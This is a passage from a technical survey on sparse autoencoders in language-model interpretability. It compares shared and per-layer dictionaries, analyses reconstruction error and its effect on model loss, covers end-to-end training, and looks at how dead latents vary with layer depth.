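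Lawson and colleagues also counted the layers at which a latent fires on more than 0.1% of tokens. On average, a latent does so at no more than about a fifth of the layers, or little more than one layer in Pythia-70m. This count depends heavily on the cut-off. With $k = 32$ and 32,768 latents, the mean firing frequency at each layer is $32/32{,}768$, or 0.098%, so an average latent falls just below the cut-off even if it fires equally often at every layer. The SAE for Pythia-1.4b has 131,072 latents and a mean frequency of 0.024%. They found that the count falls as the dictionary gets wider, which would happen even if the latents' distribution over layers stayed the same.

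### Aligning the layers with a tuned lens

The residual stream might represent the same information in different directions at different layers. A tuned lens is a learned linear map, plus a constant, that translates one layer's activations into the coordinates of the final layer. To account for this possibility, Lawson and colleagues applied existing tuned lenses before the encoder and reversed them after the decoder.

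| Model | FVU, standard | FVU, tuned lens | Delta loss, standard | Delta loss, tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 9.7% | 3.0% | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160m | 10.6% | 8.8% | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410m | 8.1% | 7.3% | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The error falls in all three models, but delta loss doubles in the largest. The two FVU columns measure different things, because Lawson and colleagues compute the tuned-lens error in the translated coordinates, where other directions may hold most of the variance. They calculate delta loss after reversing the translation. In Pythia-160m, the model predicts slightly better with the reconstruction than with the original activations, which they call surprising. In Pythia-70m, the KL divergence from the original predictions didn't fall, although the loss did.

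The translation also changes how the layers rank by error. In Pythia-70m, the shared SAE's FVU at layers 0 to 4 becomes 3.1%, 1.4%, 1.7%, 2.2% and 3.6%, which moves layer 0 from the smallest error to the second largest. The separate SAEs have errors of 7% to 14% with the same translation, almost the same as without it. It would be strange for a shared SAE to have errors two to seven times smaller than separate ones, so the two sets of errors may not have been measured in the same way.

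With alignment, the ratio over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41%, although Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to become active at more layers. On single tokens, the latents' activity became more spread out. Differences in coordinates between layers therefore don't explain why a latent is usually active at only one layer per token.

### Grouping layers by angle

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, share dictionaries only between similar layers. They measure similarity by the angle between the activations of the same token at two layers:

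$$d(x^i, x^j) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^i \cdot x^j}{\lVert x^i\rVert\,\lVert x^j\rVert}\right).$$

A distance of 0 means the same direction, 0.5 means perpendicular and 1 means opposite. The distance for each pair of layers is an average over 10 million tokens. A clustering algorithm then starts with each layer as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, where the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other.

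They use the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within each group, averaged over the groups, is below 0.2. They chose this threshold because error and loss rise faster above it.

Their figures also show how similar neighbouring layers are. When there is one group fewer than there are layers, only one pair of layers shares a group, so multiplying the average distance by the number of groups gives that pair's distance. It is about 0.19 for Pythia-160M, 0.15 for Pythia-410M and 0.14 for Pythia-1B, or cosines of roughly 0.83, 0.89 and 0.90. Lawson and colleagues also find that neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models. They subtract the mean activation first, so a large shared mean doesn't explain the trend.

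A token's activation vectors at the layers farthest apart are nearly perpendicular, with angular distances of 0.45 to 0.48. A dictionary shared by all layers therefore has to reconstruct very different vectors for the same token, which fits with the finding that a latent is usually active at only one layer for a given token.

| Model | Layers per group, from first to last |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
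| Pythia-410M | 3, 2, 2, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2, 3, 4, 2, 2, 2 |

Ghilardi and colleagues leave out the last layer of each model, where they found a distinct error pattern. In the two larger models, the biggest group of layers sharing a dictionary lies between about a third and a half of the way through the model.

Angles don't reflect every change that affects an SAE. In Pythia-410M, layers 3 to 6 are still grouped together when the layers are split into seven groups, even though the error of Lawson and colleagues' separate SAEs changes sharply between layers 4 and 5. A massive activation on a few tokens could change the error this much while barely affecting the average angle, but neither paper tests this.

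### What grouping costs

All of Ghilardi and colleagues' SAEs use $k = 128$ and 16 latents per coordinate. The table compares SAEs shared by a group of layers with SAEs trained on one layer each. Loss increases are percentages of the original cross-entropy, so they are not comparable with delta loss in nats. The figures for one SAE per layer are approximate because they are calculated from the reported gaps of about 0.015 in FVU and 0.62 percentage points in loss.

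| Model | FVU, grouped | FVU, one per layer | Loss increase, grouped | Loss increase, one per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 10.8% | about 9.3% | 6.01% | about 5.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 13.8% | about 12.3% | 5.94% | about 5.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 18.2% | about 16.7% | 6.43% | about 5.8% |

Grouping raises the error by about 9% to 16% and saves 42% to 54% of the computation. For the same computation, it works better than giving every layer a smaller SAE, which has an FVU of 11.5%, 14.6% and 18.8% on the three models.

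The choice of groups matters less than one might expect from the angles. Using groups of nearly equal size gives a slightly higher FVU on all three models, but on Pythia-160M it increases the loss by only 5.40%, about as much as using one SAE per layer.

Ghilardi and colleagues compute these measures at each layer but publish only averages and standard deviations. Their results show that similar layers can share a dictionary with a modest loss in quality, but they don't show whether the loss is larger at some depths. They have released the SAEs, so other researchers could check this.

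### Biases of a shared dictionary

In Pythia-70m, sharing a dictionary raises reconstruction error most at layer 2, by 19%. Layer 2 is also the most typical of the five layers, in that SAEs from other layers reconstruct it best. Layers 0 and 4 are the least typical, and their errors rise by only 3% and 1%. One might expect the reverse, because latents learned on one layer could also help with similar neighbouring layers.

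One possible reason is that unusual layers get their own latents, while similar layers share latents whose directions fit none of them exactly. This is a guess, because the data cover only five layers of one small model. If it is right, a hump in the middle of a shared SAE's error curve could come partly from the sharing. The separate SAEs for Pythia-70m are a useful check, and they show less of a hump.

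Even when training uses FVU, layers with large activations can have too much influence unless each layer's error is divided by its own variance. If a batch mixes two layers, one with four times the variance of the other, and the loss divides the total error by the total variance, the same relative error counts four times as much at the layer with the larger variance. Ghilardi and colleagues draw activations from a randomly selected layer of the group. This problem could arise if they select a layer for each token, but not if they select one for each batch.

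Lawson and colleagues train their SAEs with a main loss that uses FVU and an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents and uses squared error. The auxiliary loss therefore gives more weight to layers with large activations. In the widest dictionaries for Pythia-70m, the last layer's error rises together with the share of dead latents, which Lawson and colleagues attribute to the larger scale of that layer's activations.

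Group size can also affect the curve. Every SAE in Ghilardi and colleagues' study trains on a billion activations, so each layer supplies about 500 million of them in a group of two and about 250 million in a group of four. Lawson and colleagues avoid this reduction by using every token at every layer.

Sharing a dictionary also changes what counts as a dead latent. In Lawson and colleagues' SAEs, a latent is alive if it activates on any layer, so there is no separate fraction of dead latents for each layer.

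Other shared designs are less useful for comparing depths. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a router that picks one layer for each token, and the shared SAE reconstructs only that layer. Because the router is trained to reduce reconstruction error, it may avoid layers that are hard to reconstruct. Crosscoders, which Shi and colleagues use for comparison, have a separate encoder and decoder for each layer but one set of latent activations across all layers, so L0 can't be measured layer by layer.

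A shared dictionary doesn't correct for massive activations either. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan measured accounts for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, but only 11% at layer 23, the last. A shared SAE that reconstructed this direction perfectly and missed 30% of the remaining variance at every layer would have an FVU of about 2% at layers 3 and 12 and 27% at layer 23.

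## What the reconstruction error contains and what it costs the model

The fraction of variance unexplained measures the size of an SAE's error but not its direction. To find out what the reconstruction leaves out, researchers study the error vector at each token, $e = x - \hat{x}$.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear regressions to the errors of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They used 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, where reconstruction is easier, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest.

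Their first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation, using one learned vector $a$ and a constant:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x + \text{constant}.$$

To compare layers, Engels and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 closest to 50 at each layer, and the Llama Scope SAEs, which all have $k = 50$. The regression's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the error's squared length that it predicts, is low in the first few layers. It then rises quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95 and stays there, apart from a slight dip in the mid-to-late layers, until it drops steeply in the last few. Over all widths, sparsity levels and layers, they give a range of 0.70 to 0.95. One or two SAEs had an $R^2$ of zero or less, which they attribute to numerical instability.

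On Gemma 2 9B, the full activation predicts the error's length better than token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss. The exception is the first few layers, where token identity does better.

We would expect a high $R^2$ if the error consisted mostly of features that the SAE had not learned. Suppose the SAE misses two perpendicular features, with strengths 3 and 2 when present, and let $a$ be three times the first direction plus twice the second. When both features are present, the squared error is $9 + 4 = 13$, and $a \cdot x$ is also 13. When only the first is present, both are 9. The fit is looser if the strengths vary. If they follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the formula in the paper gives a correlation of 0.90, although the paper reports 0.73.

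Other kinds of error could also pass this test. If one direction of the activation marks difficult text, such as computer code, that direction would help predict the error's length regardless of what the error contained.

### Predicting the whole vector

The second regression uses a matrix $B$ to predict the error vector itself, $e \approx Bx$. Its $R^2$ varies much more, from 15% to 72%, and falls as the SAE gets wider or its L0 rises. Engels and colleagues report that it is typically about half. They conclude that the SAE mostly fails to learn some large linear subspaces (sets of directions).

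Some of this predictability is automatic. Consider a single coordinate, and suppose the errors are uncorrelated with the reconstructions. Since $x = \hat{x} + e$, the covariance of $e$ with $x$ is just the variance of $e$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Cov}(e, x)^2}{\text{Var}(e)\,\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{\text{Var}(e)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \text{FVU}.$$

An SAE that misses 20% of the variance in every direction would therefore have an $R^2$ of 20%. If it missed some directions completely and reconstructed the others perfectly, the $R^2$ would be 100%. An $R^2$ of about 50% for an SAE with an FVU of 20% or 30% does suggest that the error is concentrated in certain directions, but less strongly than it would if the baseline were zero. The link to FVU also helps explain why $R^2$ falls for wider and denser SAEs, which have smaller errors.

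Shrinkage accounts for at most part of the error that the regression predicts. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression were predicting only this shrinkage, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between the two is only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues plot results by layer only for the length of the error vector. For the whole error vector, they show results for layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and describe them as broadly similar.

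### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the error into a part that is a linear function of the activation, $Bx$, and a remainder. Engels and colleagues call these linear and nonlinear error. The two parts are uncorrelated, so the share of the activation's variance in the nonlinear part is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \text{FVU}\,(1 - R^2).$$

In the middle layers, layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part of the error stays roughly constant as the SAE gets wider at a fixed L0, so all of the improvement comes from the linear part. For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 24% and an $R^2$ of 50%, the linear and nonlinear parts are each 12% of the variance. If a wider SAE reduces the FVU to 18%, the nonlinear part is still 12% and the $R^2$ falls to about 33%. Similarly, the tokens that wider SAEs reconstruct poorly are mostly the same ones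 that narrow SAEs do. Raising L0 does reduce the nonlinear part.

At the other four layers, the nonlinear part also falls somewhat with width. Engels and colleagues are unsure of this result because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers. If it holds, the gap in error between the middle layers and the rest depends on SAE width.

They attribute the error to three sources: features too rare for the SAE to have learned, a dense component of the activation that no small set of directions can represent, and error that the SAE itself introduces by getting the directions or strengths of its latents slightly wrong. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from the first two sources and nonlinear error mostly from the third.

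To test this, they made artificial activations from the SAE's own reconstructions, so they knew the true features. They removed some latents and added known amounts of noise, either to the activations (as a dense component) or to the SAE's output (as introduced error). The estimates of the two components correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they were meant to detect, and at 0.14 or less with the other kind. But the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, even without noise, so it depends on structure in real latents that random vectors lack.

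Three further experiments at layer 20 of the 9B model compare the two parts:

- New SAEs trained on each part left 59% of the variance of the nonlinear error unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. The latents for the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test.
- Choosing the active latents with a slower search, instead of the SAE's encoder, reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.
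- Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered about as much of the model's loss as its size would predict, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part.

So nonlinear error is harder to remove, and it affects the model's loss. The loss experiment covers only one layer and does not test whether nonlinear structure accounts for the changes in error with depth.

### How later blocks change an error

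An error in the residual stream reaches the output in two ways. It stays in the running sum, because later blocks only add to the stream, and it also changes what those blocks add. For a small error at layer $\ell$, and ignoring effects on other positions, the change in the model's logits (the scores from which it computes next-token probabilities) is approximately $-J_\ell\, e$, where

$$J_\ell = U\,(I + A_{n-1}) \cdots (I + A_{\ell+1})(I + A_\ell).$$

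Here layer $\ell$ is the input to block $\ell$, $n$ is the number of blocks, and $A_k$ describes how the output of block $k$ responds to a small change in its input. $I$ is the part of the error that passes the block unchanged, and $U$ covers the final normalisation and the conversion to logits. The KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions is then approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} J_\ell^{\top} F J_\ell\, e ,$$

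where $F$ depends only on the predicted probabilities. FVU weights all directions equally, but this expression weights them by their effect on the output, and the weights differ from layer to layer. After the last block, only $U$ remains.

If later blocks didn't respond to the error, errors introduced at early layers would do less harm, because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth and an early error becomes a smaller fraction of it. Bloom's figures for GPT-2 small imply that the norm is about 3.3 times as large at layer 11 as at layer 1. An error equal to 5% of the variance at layer 1, carried along unchanged, would be about 0.5% of the variance at layer 11.

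Later blocks can enlarge the error or correct it. There is some evidence of correction in GPT-2 small. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) describes plateaus around real activations, within which a perturbation has little effect on the output. Artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lacked these plateaus, even when the latents had realistic statistics. An SAE reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so further errors may affect the output more when the model runs on one.

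Experiments with several SAEs at once fit this concern. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports the loss of Llama 3.1 8B with different sets of Llama Scope SAEs inserted. The loss was 3.55 nats with three SAEs (layers 10, 20 and 30), 7.83 nats with seven (every fourth layer from 4 to 28) and almost 10 nats with five (every sixth layer from 6 to 30). That last result is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. Since five SAEs gave a higher loss than seven, the number of SAEs isn't the only factor. Each SAE after the first also has to reconstruct activations that earlier errors have already changed, a kind of input it wasn't trained on.

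### SAE errors and random errors of the same size

Comparing an SAE's error with a random error of equal length separates the effect of the error's direction from the effect of its size. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, made this comparison with Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, on 2 million tokens in texts of 128 tokens. At each layer, he replaced the activations either with the SAE's reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original.

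The reconstruction did more damage than the random replacement at every layer. Its KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer, and its increase in loss was 2 to 4 times as large. The whole distribution over tokens shifted, so the difference did not come from a few extreme cases. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee also tested whether the reconstructions did damage because they were too short, and found that the overall loss of length had almost no effect. Rescaling each original activation to the length of its reconstruction, while keeping its direction, barely changed the model's predictions. Lengthening the reconstructions to match the originals didn't improve the predictions.

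Another possibility was that SAE errors at different positions push in the same direction and add up, while random errors cancel. To test this, Gurnee changed the activation at position 32 only. The reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of the random replacement on the predictions at positions 32 and 33, except at position 33 for layer 11. An error at layer 11 can reach the next position only through the last block's attention layer, so it has fewer routes to later tokens than an error at an early layer.

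The damage varied widely between tokens. Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random replacements for each of several tokens at layer 6. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random replacement, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between reconstruction and random damage at one layer tended to have one at other layers too, but the gap was unrelated to how common a token was.

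### Was random error a fair comparison?

Gurnee listed several possible explanations, including dense features that the L1 penalty suppresses. Representing position in GPT-2 small, for example, takes about 20 dimensions, and so about 20 active latents. His first suggestion was that the random baseline was too easy, because much of a random vector's length lies in directions that don't affect the model's output. If the model responds equally to a fraction $q$ of all directions and not at all to the rest, an error confined to the directions that matter has $1/q$ times the effect of a random one. Ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would then mean that 45% to 22% of directions matter, depending on the layer.

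In a related defence of the SAEs, a commenter argued that later blocks read the residual stream along particular feature directions and may filter out small values as noise. A random error would change each of these readings slightly, but an SAE that had found the right directions would concentrate its error on a few of them. Gurnee replied that the reconstruction should then nearly always do more damage than the random replacements, but this was not the case.

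Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested the baseline by replacing the random vector with the difference between two activations unrelated to the one they were changing. In one version both were real activations, and in the other both were random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The two versions, which both tend to point in directions in which activations vary, had nearly the same effect.

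With this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, the reconstruction and the random mixtures gave nearly the same KL divergence across SAEs with a range of L0 values. At other layers the two were generally closer than before, but how closely they matched varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. Much of Gurnee's ratio therefore reflects the shape of the activations, which differs from layer to layer, and the rest may reflect the SAEs.

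### End-to-end training at three depths

If the direction of an error affects how much it degrades the model's performance, an SAE could do better by training to reduce that degradation directly. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024) compared three kinds of SAE at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small. Each SAE took the input to a block, had 46,080 latents and was trained with an L1 penalty.

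The local SAEs minimise squared error, as usual. The end-to-end SAEs instead minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in. The downstream SAEs minimise this KL divergence together with the squared error that the splice causes at all later layers. The table compares SAEs with similar L0.

| Layer | Blocks still to come | L0, local | Delta loss, local | L0, end-to-end | Delta loss, end-to-end | L0, downstream | Delta loss, downstream |
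|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 18.4 | 0.101 | 18.6 | 0.043 | 17.9 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 39.7 | 0.099 | 36.8 | 0.124 |
| 10 | 2 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 62.3 | 0.131 | 70.2 | 0.144 |

End-to-end training removes 57% of the delta loss at layers 2 and 6, but 35% at layer 10. The layer 10 comparison is slightly unfair because the end-to-end SAE has 17% fewer active latents. Extrapolation from the two local SAEs that Braun and colleagues list for that layer suggests a reduction of a little over 40% at equal L0. Three layers are too few to establish a trend, but a smaller gain near the output would make sense if squared error predicts delta loss better when fewer blocks remain to transform the error.

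When SAEs are compared at similar delta loss instead of similar L0, the advantage of end-to-end SAEs doesn't shrink with depth. Local SAEs need 2.2, 2.5 and 2.6 times as many active latents as end-to-end SAEs at layers 2, 6 and 10. The ratio stays high at layer 10 because a local SAE there has to add many active latents to reduce its loss by much.

In these same SAEs, the length of a reconstruction matters little. The figures below are average reconstruction lengths relative to the original activation, excluding the first position of each text.

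| Layer | Local | End-to-end | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

A reconstruction with 15% of the original length has a squared error of at least $0.85^2$, or 72% of the activation's squared length. Yet this end-to-end SAE has a delta loss of 0.131 nats, close to the local SAE's 0.122 nats. Each block normalises its input, which undoes most of the shrinkage, but the proportions still change because the outputs of later blocks are large compared with the shrunken stream.

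Braun and colleagues worried that a model with an end-to-end SAE might reach the right predictions through different computations from the original model's. The later-layer activations that this SAE produces are much further from the original ones than those produced by a local SAE, and training with another random seed gives quite different latents. The downstream SAEs mostly avoid both problems, with later-layer errors similar to those of the local SAEs and latents that are stable between seeds.

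Braun and colleagues also found an example of variance that the model barely uses. At layer 10, the first principal component of the activations has almost exactly the same direction as the very large activations at the first position. The local SAE reproduces this component well at all positions. The downstream SAE reproduces it well at the first position, with a correlation of 0.996 between input and output, but poorly elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.26. Replacing the component at those other positions with values from unrelated text gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 components. Yet in one region of their map of latents, where the directions point away from this component, the local SAE had 593 latents and the downstream SAE had two. The local SAE's explained variance therefore includes information that has almost no effect on the predictions.

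### Correcting the error after training

Full end-to-end training took Braun and colleagues 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) instead trained SAEs on squared error and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced delta loss by 20% to 50% on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The method matched or exceeded full end-to-end training on the same amount of data at most sparsity levels, but did worse at the sparsest setting, $k = 20$.

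Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model around it by adding small trainable matrices to the model's blocks. This closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for Gemma Scope SAEs. In a comparison across layers of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with an L0 of 68 and a width of about 16,000, the share of the gap closed was largest at layer 9 but varied little with layer. They adapted only the blocks after the SAE in these experiments, so later blocks can learn to compensate for part of the error at a range of depths.

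Karvonen found that adjusting the SAE, adjusting the model, or inserting a small correction between them each helps, but combining them brings little further gain. A rank-2 correction, which can change the SAE's output along only two directions, achieved more than half of the benefit. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct. Part of the delta loss in a per-layer suite therefore reflects the training objective, and a brief correction at every layer could change the shape of the loss curve across layers as well as lower it.

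He also had to balance squared error against KL divergence during training and found that the ratio between them varied from about 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalised the activations. A single factor for converting squared error to KL divergence would therefore not work across a suite.

The two measures can diverge between models as well as between layers. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, an informal research log, compares middle layers of models of different sizes at a fixed sparsity. In larger models, explained variance rises, but the spliced models preserve the original behaviour less well. The log attributes the rise to the growing variance of the larger models' activations, and it explicitly does not claim a scaling law.

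### A worked comparison: layers 7 and 11 of GPT-2 small

Two SAEs in Bloom's suite are almost equally good by the usual measures of error and sparsity. The first three rows of the table come from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The activation lengths are rough estimates, equal to the total activation divided by the square root of L0.

| Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
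|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 6.92% | 6.70% |
| L0 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Delta loss | about 0.15 nats | about 0.27 nats |
| Estimated length of activation | 18.2 | 35.1 |
| Blocks still to come | 5 | 1 |

The layer-11 SAE leaves slightly less variance unexplained but increases the model's loss by about 1.8 times as much. Because Bloom rounds the original loss to 3.3, the true ratio could be from 1.6 to 2.2.

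Suppose the error from layer 7 stayed in the residual stream unchanged and no later block responded to it. By layer 11, the variance of the activations would have grown by a factor of $(35.1/18.2)^2$, or about 3.7, and the error would have shrunk from 6.92% to about 1.9% of it. If loss were proportional to this percentage, at the same rate as for the layer-11 SAE, the cost would be

$$0.27 \times \frac{1.9}{6.7} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}.$$

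The loss actually rises by about 0.15 nats, roughly twice the estimate. On this estimate, the growth of the residual stream cuts the layer-7 error's effect on the loss to less than a third, and the response of blocks 7 to 10 then doubles it. The late error raises the loss more because the residual stream grows less after it, even though the blocks that dilute the early error also amplify it.

The factor of two depends on the rough lengths and the assumption that the two errors point in equally harmful directions. Gurnee's ratios vary by layer, so that assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. A direct test would splice in the layer-7 reconstruction, measure how far the layer-11 activations move, and compare that shift with an unchanged copy of the original error.

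## Dead latents and dense latents at different depths

SAEs of the same width can differ in how many of their latents they use. In Bloom's suite for GPT-2 small, a fifth of the latents at layer 2 are dead, meaning they never fire, while every latent at layer 7 fires. Dense latents fire on a large share of tokens, and a few of them can make up much of an SAE's L0. The numbers of dead and dense latents vary with depth, partly because the language model's activations change and partly because of how researchers train the SAEs.

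### How a latent dies

Let $z_i(x)$ be the value that enters the ReLU of latent $i$. The gradient for the latent's encoder weights $w_i$ is an average over tokens:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f_i}\,\mathbf{1}[z_i(x) > 0]\,(x - b_{\text{dec}})\right].$$

If $z_i$ is negative on every token, every term is zero and training cannot change the encoder weights. The decoder column does not change either, because its gradient is proportional to the latent's activation. In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die with a positive $z_i$ if $k$ other latents have larger values on every token. A dead latent revives only if something else in the SAE changes, such as the bias or the latents with larger values.

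Many latents are dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace the difference to the mean activation $\mu$. With the biases at zero, the input to a latent splits into two parts:

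$$z_i = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part is the same for every token. If it is negative and large enough, no token can make the latent fire. For random encoder weights and a sample of 100,000 tokens, the expected share of such latents is

$$P = \Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. The share is about one in 100,000 when $\gamma = 1$ and 20% when $\gamma = 5$, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. The TopK competition kills many more, because the latents that align best with the mean win on every token.

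$\gamma^2$ equals $r$, the ratio of squared mean to variance that inflates uncentred explained variance, except that Simon and colleagues first rescale every activation vector to the same length. Across 454 layers of 19 models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents is 0.82 for ReLU deaths and 0.89 for TopK deaths.

Latents can also die during training. In one SAE that started with no dead latents, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of them. The dead latents in Bloom's suite more likely died during training too, because he initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that extreme tokens barely affect. This removes most of the mean offset before training starts.

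### Remedies

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly. According to Bloom, the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty spike after a large resampling, and training then needs time to settle.

Ghost gradients avoid that interruption by giving dead latents a gradient through an exponential. Bloom applied them once a latent had been inactive for 5,000 training steps. They help little when the mean offset is large. Simon and colleagues suspect this is because the exponential of a very negative number is close to zero, which leaves almost no gradient.

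Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE missed. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error and $\hat{e}$ is its reconstruction from the $k_{\text{aux}}$ largest dead latents, training adds a small multiple of $\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$ to the loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that, for SAEs with 9,216 latents on Gemini text embeddings, this reduced the share of dead latents from 29% to 0.4% at $k = 64$ and from 14% to 2% at $k = 128$.

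This loss also applies a ReLU, so a latent whose input is always negative still gets no gradient. At the middle layer of the protein model ESM3, the loss cut the share of dead latents from about 75% to 25%, while starting the bias at the centre of the activations kept that share near zero throughout.

Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. Each latent then responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction, so its first activations are more likely to be useful. Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. With this initialization and the auxiliary loss, 7% died in their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents.

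In a TopK SAE, researchers can also start with a large $k$ and lower it gradually, so that more latents fire and receive gradients early in training. The SmolLM2 suite used this kind of schedule. But Simon and colleagues note that lowering $k$ can kill latents that were alive at the start, so the schedule doesn't guarantee a low share of dead latents.

### How many tokens it takes to call a latent dead

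Researchers can't observe that a latent never fires, only that it didn't fire in some sample. If a latent has firing frequency $p$ and tokens are independent, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

| Latent fires once in | Silent for 8,192 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 44% | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
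| 100,000 tokens | 92% | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| 1 million tokens | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

The first column uses the sample size from Marks's check of Bloom's suite. The second applies to Llama Scope, where He and colleagues check for inactive latents over 100,000 tokens and aim for about 10% of the dictionary to be inactive. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens will almost always fire in a sample of that size, but more than a third of those that fire once in 100,000 will not. If 27% of a dictionary's latents fired once in 100,000 tokens, about 10% of the dictionary would look inactive even if no latent were dead.

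Latents in a wider SAE are more likely to fail the same test. In Llama Scope's SAEs with 32,768 latents, a latent that fires at a hundredth of the mean frequency has a 22% chance of looking dead over 100,000 tokens. In those with 131,072 latents, the chance is 68%, because the mean frequency is a quarter as high.

Tokens aren't independent either. A latent for a specialised topic may fire ten times in one article and then not fire again for thousands of articles. If a latent's activations always come in runs of ten, the exponent shrinks by a factor of ten. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 then has a 37% chance of looking dead over 100,000 tokens, compared with 0.005% if its activations were independent.

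Simon and colleagues found that the measured share of dead latents levels off at around 100,000 examples. Their SAEs have 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, so the average latent fires about 20 times as often as in the wide Llama Scope SAEs, and the result may not carry over to those. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens to identify dead latents, as does *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026).

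Even a long sample doesn't fully separate dead latents from those that rarely fire. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which trains SAEs on artificial activations, more latents were counted as dead at an L0 of 15, despite an auxiliary loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely for the test to detect.

The sampling problem can distort a depth curve even when a researcher uses the same number of tokens at every layer. In Bloom's suite, the mean firing frequency is 0.05% at layer 0 and 0.29% at layer 9. The average latent at layer 0 therefore needs almost six times as many tokens to fire as many times as the average latent at layer 9.

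### Dead shares by depth

The suites disagree about where latents die.

| Model | L0 | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (Bloom) | 12 to 71 | 14% to 20% dead at layers 0 to 3 | none dead from layer 6 |
| SmolLM2 | about 46 | none dead | none dead |
| Geneformer | 32 | none dead at layer 0 | 1.5% dead at layer 16 |
| ESM3 (Simon and colleagues) | 64 | over 80% dead | under 20% dead |

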